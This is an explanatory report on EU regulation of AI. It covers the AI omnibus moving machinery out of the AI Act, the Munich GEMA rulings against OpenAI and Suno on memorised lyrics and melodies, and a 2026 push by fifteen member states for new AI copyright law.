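They also write that the AI Act's obligations "no longer apply" to safety components in machines. But those obligations had never begun to apply, and they will not apply to the products that stayed in Section A before August 2028. Until then, neither forklift makers nor lift makers have to meet them. Article 8 sets the Commission a deadline but does not bring machines back under the AI Act if the Commission misses it. In that case, lifts would have AI requirements, while forklifts would have only the existing machinery rules.

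In practice, the deadline for the delegated act is earlier than August 2028, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object once the Commission adopts it, and either can extend that period by another two. To allow for the full four months, the Commission must send them the act by the beginning of April 2028. Manufacturers need it well before that, because they have to design their machines and get them assessed.

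According to Ståhl and Romani, the Commission had launched the work by August 2026. They want a timetable with milestones, and machine makers have a similar interest in one. The Commission discusses machinery law with governments, industry and assessors in an expert group. The group's next meeting is tentatively set for 22 October, according to the draft minutes of a session held the day before the trilogue broke down in April (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026).

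### Relying on the AI Act's standards

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who doubts the product complies has to show why. Without a standard, the manufacturer has to show that its own solution complies.

No harmonised standards yet exist for the AI requirements that the Commission will add to the Machinery Regulation. Under the regulation's new Article 20(10), a system that complies with the AI Act's standards counts as meeting the corresponding machinery requirements until machinery standards for high-risk AI are available. Machine makers will therefore probably start by working from the AI Act's standards, even though they have left the Act.

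So far there are few finished standards for high-risk AI to borrow. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of its October 2026 update, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that they had published one, on quality management. The others, including those a maker of safety cameras would need most, were still in development.

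Ståhl and Romani accept that the arrangement gives some continuity, but they point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. This limits what Article 20(10) can do. If the delegated act left out post-market monitoring, for example, a manufacturer could ignore a standard on the subject without breaking machinery law.

The omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law at the same time. These standards resemble the "bridge standards" that Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had proposed as an alternative to moving whole sectors. The requirement applies to both sections of Annex I, so machine makers could benefit too.

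### A narrower definition of "safety component"

The change with the widest reach outside machinery is the new definition of a safety component. According to recital 7, the old definition left providers unsure whether their systems were covered and risked classifying too many of them as high-risk.

Under the new definition, whether a component has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, which the provider determines. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

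The narrowing is limited, because a component still counts if its failure would endanger people, and Article 6(1b) expressly applies this test to the kinds of software that Article 6(1a) would otherwise exclude. Calling a system a convenience feature does not exempt it if a fault could injure someone. Article 6(1b) refers only to health and safety, not property, so optimisation software that could at worst ruin a workpiece is probably now outside the high-risk category.

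On 19 May the European Commission published examples in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, note that the guidelines create no new obligations. The guidelines also date from before the omnibus became law, but they are still the best indication of how the Commission thinks. The legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, reports that AI-based collision detection in machinery is a safety component, whereas AI that forecasts crop yields is not. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* gives an intermediate example, software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently, which could be a safety component if a malfunction might produce carbon monoxide.

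Ståhl and Romani worry that any further narrowing could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. The present wording keeps it there, because an emergency brake's sole purpose is to prevent a collision.

Under Article 6(1c), a product that needs an independent assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals, no longer meets the second condition for high-risk AI. This helps the electrical industry by removing part of the problem that ZVEI's members faced when radio equipment stayed in Section A. It may also help machine makers, because a robot with a wireless connection can fall under radio law as well as machinery law. Without Article 6(1c), some connected machines might have come back under the AI Act through radio law.

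### What stayed in Section A

The eleven product laws still in Section A cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices such as blood tests. The boundary can look arbitrary, since AI that keeps a lift door from closing on a passenger is under the AI Act, while the Machinery Regulation covers AI that keeps a forklift from hitting a warehouse worker.

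For manufacturers that remain under the AI Act, Article 2(13) gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to identify duplicate duties that they can drop. The Commission's delegated acts must specify which AI systems and duties are affected and under what conditions, and they may not lower the overall level of protection.

For a maker of medical devices, the obvious candidate for this treatment is quality management, which medical device law already requires. Monitoring after the sale and incident reporting do not qualify, because Article 2(13) covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Act has separate provisions for coordinating those two duties with medical device law.

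How much relief this brings depends on how strictly the Commission compares the laws. If it holds to the view in recital 37 that the AI Act does not duplicate the product laws, it may find few duties to limit. DIGITALEUROPE's complaint about medical devices was fair, though Article 2(13) gives these devices a new route to lighter duties. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can build the AI checks into their existing risk and quality management.

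The sections also differ in what they require of assessors. Those that check AI in a lift or a medical device need a separate designation under the AI Act. The omnibus lets bodies that already work under a Section A law assess AI for the time being, but they must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028, half a year before the duties begin. Machinery assessors don't need this designation. Given the shortage of assessors that DIGITALEUROPE had described, this could be one of the more useful parts of the deal for machine makers, if enough machinery assessors understand AI.

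### The new dates and existing models

Many systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after the new start dates, 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Under Article 111(2), the duties do not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. If a manufacturer sells a single lift with a new AI door sensor in July 2028, it may keep selling that model for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch products shortly before the deadline and to avoid improving the AI afterwards.

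Machine makers may not benefit from Article 111(2), because it exempts older models from the AI Act, while their new duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. Unless the Commission puts a similar rule into the delegated act, a robot model launched in 2027 could need new documentation and a new assessment in August 2028. The machinery industry would then have given up a generous exemption in return for leaving the AI Act. VDMA is therefore likely to ask for a grace period for existing models.

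### A robot cell before and after the change

A German manufacturer might sell a robot arm in a fenced cell with one open side. A camera system with a trained model monitors the opening and stops the arm when a person approaches. A separate AI program adjusts the arm's speed to shorten each work cycle.

The camera system remains high-risk, as it was under the original Act, because its purpose is to prevent injury and machinery law requires an independent check. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation divides products that need special attention into two parts. For Part A, which includes safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, an independent body must always be involved. For Part B, which includes other devices that detect people, manufacturers may assess their products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

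It is unclear whether a model trained once and then frozen is "self-evolving". An industry paper, *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, warned that disagreement over which products need which procedure can significantly affect machine design. For the camera, the answer may make little difference at first. According to the European Commission's minutes, the existing machinery standards cover the new AI requirements only in part, so the manufacturer would probably have to call in an independent body either way. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that AI in a product remains high-risk even if the manufacturer can use standards to avoid this outside check.

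The speed program is not high-risk if the worst it can do is slow down production. But a faster arm takes longer to stop, so if the program could run the arm too fast to stop before reaching a person, its failure would endanger health. The program would then count as a safety component, even though it is an optimiser. A sensible manufacturer would build in a fixed speed limit that the AI cannot override.

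| | Original AI Act | After the AI omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Camera AI that stops the arm | High-risk; AI Act duties from 2 August 2027, in addition to machinery law | High-risk; Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, with added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Speed AI that cannot cause injury | Not high-risk, though the definition left some doubt | Expressly not high-risk |
| Speed AI whose failure could injure someone | High-risk, same duties as the camera AI | High-risk, same duties as the camera AI |
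| Factory that uses the camera AI | Deployer duties from 2 August 2027 | No deployer duties under the AI Act |

Under the original Act, the manufacturer would have had to comply with both the AI Act and machinery law from August 2027. The AI Act would have required it to document the camera's training images, test them for gaps, set up AI quality management and prepare to report incidents. The body that examined the cell under machinery law would have checked the AI requirements in the same procedure.

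Under the amended Act, the manufacturer has to comply only with the Machinery Regulation from January 2027. Ståhl and Romani write that this law currently contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It does not deal with training data, but the European Commission's minutes refer to its new AI safety requirements. According to the minutes, a certificate issued under the old Directive remains valid until it expires, but a manufacturer may need a supplementary one covering AI safety. By August 2028 the manufacturer will also have to meet whatever requirements the delegated act sets. If that act follows the AI Act closely, the company will have to document the same training images and report the same accidents as under the original plan, but a year later and under a different law.

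The speed program has no high-risk duties under either version, though the cell as a whole must still be safe. The AI Act's general duty to support staff in learning about AI does apply to the program. Read literally, Article 2(2) removes this duty for the camera system, even though that system protects lives and the speed program is harmless. Few companies are likely to divide their training this way.

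### How much of Merz's demand the law meets

Merz asked for industrial AI to be freed from the Act, but the omnibus moved only one of twelve product laws, the one on machinery. That change is more significant than one law in twelve would imply, because robots, machine tools and forklifts are among the main places where factory AI can injure someone. German industry had also pressed hardest for a change in this sector. Much other factory AI would not have been classed as high-risk anyway.

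The amended AI Act mainly changes which law governs AI in machines, with equivalent duties to follow. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the practical benefit as one conformity assessment instead of two. This somewhat overstates what the omnibus changed, since the original Act already allowed a combined procedure. The more certain gains are a year's delay, a single set of rules, no second designation for assessors and fewer duties for customers.

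DIGITALEUROPE's estimate of up to €600,000 in first-year savings is difficult to reconcile with this list. Companies would save some money by not having to maintain two systems of documentation. But good training data, testing and incident reporting cost about the same under either law, and if the Commission carries these duties over in full, much of the expense will return in 2028. VDMA had been wary of the conditions attached to the transfer. The most important one, that the Commission must match the AI Act's protection, may also prevent the unions' worst fears from coming true.

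The outcome matches the government's reply to the Bundesrat much more closely, which had asked for an end to double regulation without weaker protection, and for assessments under the product laws. For machines, Germany got its request on assessments in full. Whether double regulation ends without weakening protection will depend on the delegated act. German officials can comment on the act in the expert consultations, but neither they nor their ministers in the Council can amend it.

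## The Munich rulings on AI and music, and the gaps they left

A chamber of the Munich I Regional Court (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) has ruled on how copyright applies to generative AI in two cases brought by GEMA, the music collecting society. GEMA won against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, and against Suno, an American company whose software generates finished songs, in July 2026. Both victories depended on facts that most rights holders would struggle to prove.

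### GEMA v OpenAI: song lyrics inside a language model

The first case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, among them Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics, lyricist and first verse. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the text must have come from the model. According to the published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the answers contained the lyrics in altered but clearly recognisable form.

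OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on these lyrics. It argued that a model does not store texts and that its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, only reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the answers. To show how easily a user can do this, it gave ChatGPT thirteen small riddles whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, whose questions had given away little more than a title. For some tests, GEMA's lawyers had set up custom chatbots with the instruction that they were experts who knew all lyrics. This instruction did not contain the lyrics themselves, though it may have made the chatbots more likely to answer.

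The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that training had fixed the texts themselves in the parameters, not just information about them such as grammar or common word sequences. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance.

The court held that memorisation counts as reproduction because EU law defines reproduction as copying by any means and in any form. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards much of the original recording and is still a copy. GEMA did not have to show where in the model a lyric was located, since some image files also scatter their information. It was enough that a user could display the text on a screen by asking a simple question.

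Some lawyers had expected the opposite. At a Berlin conference in February 2024, the law professor Franz Hofmann argued that a work stored in a model would not be a reproduction, because people cannot perceive it directly (reported in Suilmann 2024, *Generative KI im Spiegel des Urheberrechts*). However, the Court of Justice has long treated music on a memory card as a copy, although people cannot perceive an MP3 file directly either.

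The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and answers or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose how extensively it used the lyrics and what it earned, and pay damages. It is liable for the answers because it controls the system, but a user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer can be responsible instead. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that attributing the altered lyrics to their authors violated the authors' general personality rights.

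Complying with the order may be difficult. The AI researcher Jakob Uszkoreit told the Berlin conference that it is much harder to show that something is not stored in a model than to show that it is.

### Why the text and data mining exception did not apply

OpenAI relied on section 44b of the Copyright Act, the general text and data mining exception. The court divided the process into three phases: collecting works and converting them into a dataset, analysing that dataset to train the model, and using the finished model. It accepted that the exception applies to AI training in principle and covers the copies a developer makes while assembling the dataset. But it held that the exception does not cover copies that remain in the finished model, because these serve no further analysis.

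Authors receive no payment under the exception because lawmakers assumed that extracting information from a work does not harm its market. LG München I held that this assumption fails when the model retains the work itself. It also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because authors would then bear, without compensation, a risk that only the developer had created.

The court went further in one passage, writing that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology. Elsewhere in the judgment, it noted that researchers had found no complete way to stop models from reproducing training data. Together, these statements could put the training of most large models outside the exception.

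The court did not have to go that far, because GEMA had challenged only the copies in the models and their answers, not the collection of the lyrics. If a model has learned from a song without retaining it, a developer can still argue that the exception covers the training. GEMA's opt-out, which did not affect the result in this case, would then be decisive.

### Kneschke v LAION: a German ruling for the other side

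The photographer Robert Kneschke had already lost a case about data collection against LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg that published a free dataset of almost six billion image links with descriptions. LAION had downloaded the images, including one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock photo agency's website, to check whether they matched their descriptions.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under section 60d, the exception for scientific research. The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, a month after GEMA's victory over OpenAI, and considered section 44b applicable as well. The agency's terms of use forbade automated downloading in ordinary prose, but the court was not satisfied that software could have interpreted such a reservation in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The court allowed a further appeal to the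 Federal Court of Justice.

The Hamburg and Munich courts reached opposite outcomes, but their reasoning is largely compatible. The Munich judges took their three phases partly from the first Hamburg judgment. LAION had only assembled a dataset, so the dispute involved no trained model from which anyone could have retrieved Kneschke's picture. He objected to the assembly of the dataset, a stage GEMA had not challenged. LAION could also rely on the research exception, which the Munich court refused to OpenAI because the company had not claimed to meet the conditions for a research organisation.

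Kneschke had an advantage over most rights holders because LAION's list of links was public and he could find his own photograph in it. A commercial developer that keeps its training data secret is harder to sue.

### GEMA v Suno: melodies and a model trained in America

The Suno case (LG München I, 2026) concerned only the music, not the lyrics, of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a broad genre such as "Latino Pop", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The court found the original music clearly recognisable in the output.

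Suno replied that the lyrics had largely determined the tune, since the number of syllables and their stress shape rhythm and melody. It also objected to GEMA's method. GEMA had entered 338 prompts for the six songs, 176 of them for "Atemlos", and submitted the one result per song that showed the infringement most plainly.

The judges, who had played all the recordings in court, answered that composers can set the same words to completely different melodies. Entering an identical prompt again does not steer the model towards a particular result. This is convincing on the question of storage, because a model that had never learned the tune of "Atemlos" would be very unlikely to produce it even on the 176th attempt, and "Mambo No. 5" took only four attempts. But the selection makes it hard to say how often an ordinary user would get such a close copy. Suno considered it unusual for users to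 enter existing lyrics, while GEMA called it common.

The court also cited a 2025 study in which Roh and colleagues gave Suno's model nonsense words that imitated the sound of well-known lyrics. The model often produced music very close to the original song. That result weakens Suno's argument that GEMA had to supply the complete text to get a match.

GEMA won on almost everything, as the table shows.

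| What GEMA objected to | Where it happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs to train the model | United States | Prohibited |
| Storing the songs in the model | Germany | Prohibited |
| Offering the music generator to the public | Germany | Prohibited as communication to the public, but not as making available |
| Generating altered versions of the songs | Germany | Prohibited, with the same distinction |

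GEMA lost only on the distinction in the last two rows. The court rejected its claim under the right of making a work available, which means giving the public access to it at times and places of their choice. The court instead granted GEMA's alternative claim, under the wider right of communication to the public. Because the defeat was so minor, Suno has to pay all the costs.

GEMA claimed damages for only four of the songs. One of the three writers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" had not signed an agreement with GEMA for the case. His co-writers could have the infringement stopped without him, but their agreements alone were probably not enough to claim damages.

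Suno also argued that a provider that publishes the summary of training content required by Article 53 of the AI Act has met all its copyright obligations and needs no licence. The prohibitions show that this argument failed, so a developer can meet its transparency duty under the AI Act and still infringe copyright.

### Which law applied to the training in the United States

Suno had trained its model entirely in the United States and argued that a German court had no jurisdiction over copies made there. GEMA relied on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act, which allows a collecting society with claims against the same infringer in several court districts to bring them all before one court. When lawmakers drafted the original version in 1962, their example was an event organiser who moved from town to town playing music without a licence.

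LG München I made bold use of a rule about travelling organisers by applying it across borders. Suno was infringing copyright in Germany, so GEMA could add its claims about the training in the United States. The judges found a sufficient link to Germany because GEMA is based there, most of the songwriters are German, and the acts in the two countries were closely connected.

In copyright, a court with jurisdiction applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, which may not be the court's own. The Munich court therefore applied German law to the copies in Germany. For the training, GEMA and Suno both based their arguments on US law, and Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig also reads the judgment as applying US law, according to Cornelißen's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026).

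The main issue under American law was fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Suno cited two American decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges had found AI training highly transformative, meaning that it uses works for a new purpose. GEMA answered that Suno's songs compete directly with the originals. Since the court prohibited the training copies, Suno's fair use defence must have failed.

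The facts were unfavourable to Suno. It had taken the recordings from YouTube with software that bypassed a technical barrier to downloading, and its product serves the same market as the songs it copied. A developer that bought its recordings and built a different kind of tool, such as one that identifies musical genres, would probably have a better fair use defence.

### Appeals and the case at the EU's Court of Justice

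Both judgments come from a court of first instance. The OpenAI case is on appeal at the Higher Regional Court of Munich (6 U 3662/25 e), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending. The published version of the Suno judgment mentions no appeal, though one may have been filed. GEMA can enforce the prohibitions before the judgments become final if it provides security of €200,000 for each prohibition against OpenAI and €150,000 for each against Suno.

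The EU's Court of Justice could overrule much of the reasoning in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), which was still pending in January 2026. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued over an answer in which Google's chatbot summarised an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. In April 2025, a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions:

- Does a chatbot communicate a press article to the public when its answer partly matches the article's text?
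- Does training a language model involve reproduction?
- If it does, does the text and data mining exception cover that reproduction?
- Is the provider responsible when a user's prompt leads the chatbot to reproduce the text?

The Court of Justice's answers will bind courts throughout the EU. If the Court extends the exception to copies that remain in a model, GEMA will lose much of its case about storage, though it could still object to recognisable lyrics in the model's output. If the Court excludes AI training from the exception, as Staats wants lawmakers to do, developers in the EU will need licences even for works whose rights holders have not opted out.

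The Munich judges could have referred their own questions to the EU Court of Justice in the OpenAI case. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they thought the exception so clearly inapplicable that a referral was unnecessary, and they pointed to the Hungarian case. Their confidence is a little surprising, because they acknowledge in the same judgment that legal scholars disagree on the question.

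### Proving that a developer used a work

GEMA did not have to prove in either case that its songs were in the training data, because OpenAI and Suno did not dispute it. The judges could then compare the songs with the models' outputs and infer that the models had stored them. A rights holder has a much harder task if the developer does not admit using the work, because, as Cornelißen notes, claimants can usually prove that a work was used in training only if they can recognise it in the output.

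Suno told the court that its model was too small to store even 1 percent of its training data. The court called this irrelevant, since GEMA only had to prove the storage of six songs. But if Suno is right, the model holds no retrievable copy of the great majority of the recordings used to train it, and their composers could not repeat GEMA's test.

The method also favours famous works. Researchers suspect that models memorise a text or song mainly because it appears many times in the training data, and both judgments cite this explanation. "Atemlos" appears on many websites and in many recorded versions. A song that a little-known band uploaded once may have helped to train the same model, but it is much less likely to reappear in recognisable form.

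Researchers can instead measure the probability a model assigns to each successive word of a text. An unusually high probability suggests that the model has memorised the text. OpenAI's programming interface let users request these values, but not every provider offers them. Because the technique looks for memorised content, it would also be of little help to the little-known band.

Better safeguards could make proof even harder. GEMA obtained its evidence by entering protected lyrics word for word, which Suno said it now blocks. The block protects songwriters against copies of their songs, but it could also leave them unable to show that Suno had trained on those songs. GEMA complained that such filters do nothing about the copies inside the model.

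Although the use was undisputed, the Suno case took a lot of work. GEMA signed special agreements with the songwriters or their representatives and commissioned expert reports on the melodies. The court heard a witness on whether a now-deceased composer had written the music of "Daddy Cool" alone, and it had to interpret the power of attorney the composer had left. This work produced prohibitions for six songs, while GEMA represents a vast repertoire. A freelance composer could hardly afford to do the same for a single song.

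Staats suggests that lawmakers make proof easier for rights holders. They could, for example, presume that a developer used a work unless the developer shows otherwise. That would help with works that leave no trace in the output, but only where EU or German law governs the training.

### Reaching training outside the EU

The Suno judgment seems to show that German rights holders can stop training in the United States, but this success is hard to repeat because only collecting societies can use Section 131. A newspaper publisher or photographer suing alone would need another basis for bringing acts in the United States before a German court.

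American law would then govern such a claim. An opt-out under section 44b has no direct effect on copies made in California, and German lawmakers cannot change the fair use doctrine. If American appeals courts decide that AI training is generally fair use, a German court applying American law would have to follow them.

Enforcement is also uncertain. The Munich judges acknowledged that a state may enforce its judgments abroad only with the other state's consent. GEMA can seek fines in Germany if Suno ignores the prohibition on training. But if Suno has no assets there, GEMA will probably need an American court's help to collect the fines. Suno does have a commercial reason to comply if it wants to keep its German subscribers.

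German law applies more easily to what happens in Germany than to what happens abroad. In both cases, copies of the model were on servers in Germany. Suno's were there because an outside provider keeps data close to users to shorten response times. A company could avoid the German claim about storage by moving those servers to another country, but it would still be liable for recognisable songs that it delivers to users in Germany. If the training also took place abroad and a song is not recognisable in the output, its composer has almost no claim left under German law.

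The AI Act does little to close this gap. It requires a copyright policy even for models trained elsewhere, but participants at the Berlin conference doubted that rights holders could base their own legal claims on this requirement.

Stricter rules on training could make the problem worse. Suilmann reports that Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property in Amsterdam, warned at the same conference that developers would move their training abroad if they had to pay for it in Europe. Hubig likewise concluded from the Suno judgment that a rule covering only training is inadequate, which is why the German government wants providers to pay when their systems generate content in the EU.

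## The call by fifteen EU states for new copyright law, November 2026

The German parliament cannot repeal the text and data mining exception, because the 2019 directive obliges every member state to have one. Germany therefore needed other member states' support to change the rule at EU level. On 17 November 2026, Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported that Germany and ten other countries were urging the Commission to propose new legislation to protect copyright in the age of AI. Three days later, Wolfram Weimer, the federal commissioner for culture, took the appeal to a meeting of the EU's culture and media ministers in Brussels. By then fourteen countries had joined Germany.

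### The governments behind the appeal

Press reports identify six of the fifteen states, including Germany. Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, names France, Poland and Spain as supporters of the German initiative. Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, adds Austria and the Netherlands. Neither lists the other nine, but they probably include some of Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia, which had raised the subject in May together with Germany, Spain and Austria.

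Poland and the Netherlands are the most surprising of the six, because both voted against the 2019 copyright directive. Poland then challenged part of it at the Court of Justice and lost. That case was about the duty of platforms such as YouTube to check what users upload, so Poland has not necessarily changed its position. The appeal also brought Germany together with Spain, which a few months earlier had opposed moving machines out of the AI Act's direct scope.

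It is not clear which twelve governments did not join the call, or why. When the Council of the European Union asked governments for their views in 2025, most of those that replied wanted immediate further action, but a few urged caution about new measures on transparency and licensing. Others may share the aim but prefer to wait for the results of the Commission's consultation.

Reports also differ on the number of countries. On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, reported that thirteen European countries had called for a revision of copyright law on Germany's initiative, to make AI companies pay creators. That matches neither the eleven countries of 17 November nor the fifteen of 20 November. The report may be late coverage of the November appeal with a wrong or outdated count, since the demand and the leading country are the same, but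 it could also describe a second appeal, perhaps by a different set of ministers.

### Payment, transparency, enforcement and access

The fifteen governments want the Commission to propose a law as soon as possible, and want authors and other rights holders to be paid appropriately when AI companies use their works. According to Hesse, Weimer also wants more transparency about training data, better ways to enforce existing rights, and continued lawful access to protected works for AI companies. The other governments may not support all three equally.

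Of the ministers' requests, payment most clearly needs a new law. Rights holders who have opted out can already demand a licence fee, at least in theory. The directive provides no fee for all other works, and no court or authority can add one, so the EU would have to amend the directive or pass a separate law to require payment for them.

The Commission could improve transparency somewhat without new legislation by revising the template for the AI Act's training data summary to ask for more internet domains or more precise descriptions of datasets. It could hardly require a list of every song and article, because a recital of the Act says the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. Allowing songwriters to look up a single title would require an amendment to the Act.

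Enforcement could be strengthened partly under existing law and partly through new legislation. The AI Office could check companies' copyright policies more strictly, and EU law already lets courts order a company to hand over specified evidence. However, the claimant must first present reasonably available evidence of the infringement, and a little-known band whose song never reappears in a model's output has none. The presumption of use that Staats proposes would help the band, but it would need legislation.

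Weimer's point about access for AI companies is hard to reconcile with the rest. If AI companies are assured access to a newspaper's archive, the newspaper can ask for money but cannot refuse permission. Article 4 lets rights holders refuse by opting out, whereas the German levy on copying devices pays authors but does not let them refuse.

Rights holders have different interests. A collecting society can do well under a system in which anyone may use the works for a fee. A publisher that fears a chatbot will replace its website may care more about keeping its articles out of the model. Wording such as "appropriate payment" is acceptable to both, which probably made it easier to find fifteen signatories. The disagreement would emerge once the Commission had to draft a specific legal provision.

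Weimer's office presented the copyright appeal together with the protection of minors online. The ministers also discussed a planned EU Kids Act, which would set age limits for social media and protect minors from addictive features and unwanted contact.

### How the demand grew from May 2025

Culture ministers had been discussing AI and copyright for some time, and Germany was not among the first to press the matter. Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Spain put it on the ministers' agenda in May 2025, with oral support from France, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2025). The title of their agenda item referred to safeguarding copyright and "ensuring transparency under the AI Act", so they seem to have been thinking mainly of existing rules then.

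On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI with 460 votes in favour. The resolution describes current copyright law as "insufficient" for licensing works to generative AI and calls for an additional legal framework. Parliament wants a working licensing market that restores rights holders' bargaining power. Axel Voss of the CDU, Merz's party, led work on the resolution and had also steered the 2019 copyright directive through Parliament.

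IPPT's *EU-Report and motion on copyright and generative AI*, a summary from February 2026, lists more specific proposals in the text that went to the vote, including a General Copyright Protection Regulation, transparency obligations, and a register of machine-readable opt-outs that the EU's intellectual property office would manage. A central register would prevent disputes over whether software could read an opt-out, as in the Kneschke case. Developers would only have to consult one database, and photographers would not have to rely on a stock agency's website. The register would help less with works that circulate in thousands of unlabelled copies, because a developer has to recognise a work before looking it up.

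The resolution refers to "evidence of the widespread violation of copyright rules" by AI providers, including the use of pirated sources and disregard for opt-outs. Some of this is well documented, but the Court of Justice has yet to decide whether training without a licence is unlawful in general. The resolution also puts the cultural and creative sector at about 4 percent of EU value added and 6.9 percent of gross domestic product. Total value added and GDP are almost the same, so the percentages must come from different definitions of the sector.

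In *“Voss Report” receives overwhelming majority!* (2026), the Authors' Rights Initiative welcomed the vote on behalf of 140,000 German authors and performers and said it put pressure on the Commission. That pressure is only political, because Parliament used an ordinary own-initiative report, which does not trigger the procedure for formally requesting a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Such a request needs a majority of all members, and 460 votes would have been more than enough.

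Sixteen days later, the European Parliament voted to move all twelve product laws out of the AI Act's direct scope. So there were majorities for both stronger copyright and lighter industrial rules in Strasbourg, as there were in Berlin.

In May the eight governments brought Parliament's resolution to the culture ministers. Their paper, the Council of the European Union's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026), quotes the resolution at length but asks for much less: a "thorough assessment" of the copyright framework and an exchange of views on possible proposals. By November, fifteen states were asking for a bill.

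France's role changed too. The ministers debated the subject for nearly an hour on 12 May at Spain's request. Szczepanski (2026) noted in *AI and Copyright* that France barely took part and that its culture minister was absent. By November, France was among the fifteen states calling for new copyright law. It has more than a seventh of the EU's population, so its support counts for more in a vote than that of several smaller countries together.

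### The Commission's review and the ministers' impatience

The Commission had started its own review before the ministers demanded a law, so the fifteen were trying to speed up and shape an existing project. In April 2026 the Commission told Parliament that it would re-examine EU copyright legislation and hold a public consultation in the summer, according to the Council of the European Union's May paper. The project is called the "Targeted Initiative for a Better Copyright Environment for European Creativity and Innovation". In Schlinger's report, Weimer's office refers to an initiative by almost the same name and calls it an important step towards European rules.

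The fifteen states had some reason to be impatient. Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI* reported in May that the Commission planned to publish an AI strategy for creative content in the first quarter of 2027. A strategy announces what the Commission intends to do, and AI companies can ignore it. A review may also end with guidelines or a recommendation, which would not give authors any new legal claims.

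In July, the European Commission (2026) sent Parliament a friendly but noncommittal reply. It wrote that it "fully shares" the aim of keeping the copyright framework relevant as generative AI develops and of dealing with rights holders' problems. It also defended the 2019 directive as a balanced approach that encourages innovation and investment. These statements are compatible with plans for anything from a new payment right to a modest standard for opt-outs.

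The reports on the November meeting mention no promise from the Commission to produce a bill by a specific date. Hesse points out that the appeal by itself creates no new duties for AI companies.

The Commission proposed the last copyright directive in September 2016, the EU adopted it in April 2019, and member states had until June 2021 to write it into national law. At the same pace, a directive proposed in mid-2027 would reach national law in early 2032. A regulation would take less time because it would apply directly, without being written into national law. Lawmakers also face no deadline on copyright like the one that led them to pass the AI omnibus in eight months.

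Cornelißen reports that Germany also answered the consultation separately, proposing that AI providers pay for generating content in the EU. Neither Hesse nor Schlinger says that the joint appeal included this model. The fourteen other governments have backed appropriate payment in general, but Germany would still have to convince them of its model.

### Reactions from rights holders and the technology side

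Collecting societies welcomed the appeal. Tobias Holzmüller, the chief executive of GEMA, called it a significant step and thanked Weimer for leading it, according to Schlinger. Holzmüller wrote that Europe was finally making progress with legislation against the "theft" of protected works by AI, which was premature because there was no bill. GESAC, the European umbrella organisation of authors' societies, was more cautious, describing a strong signal and a growing recognition that legislation is necessary. GEMA is a member of GESAC, so their reactions are not independent.

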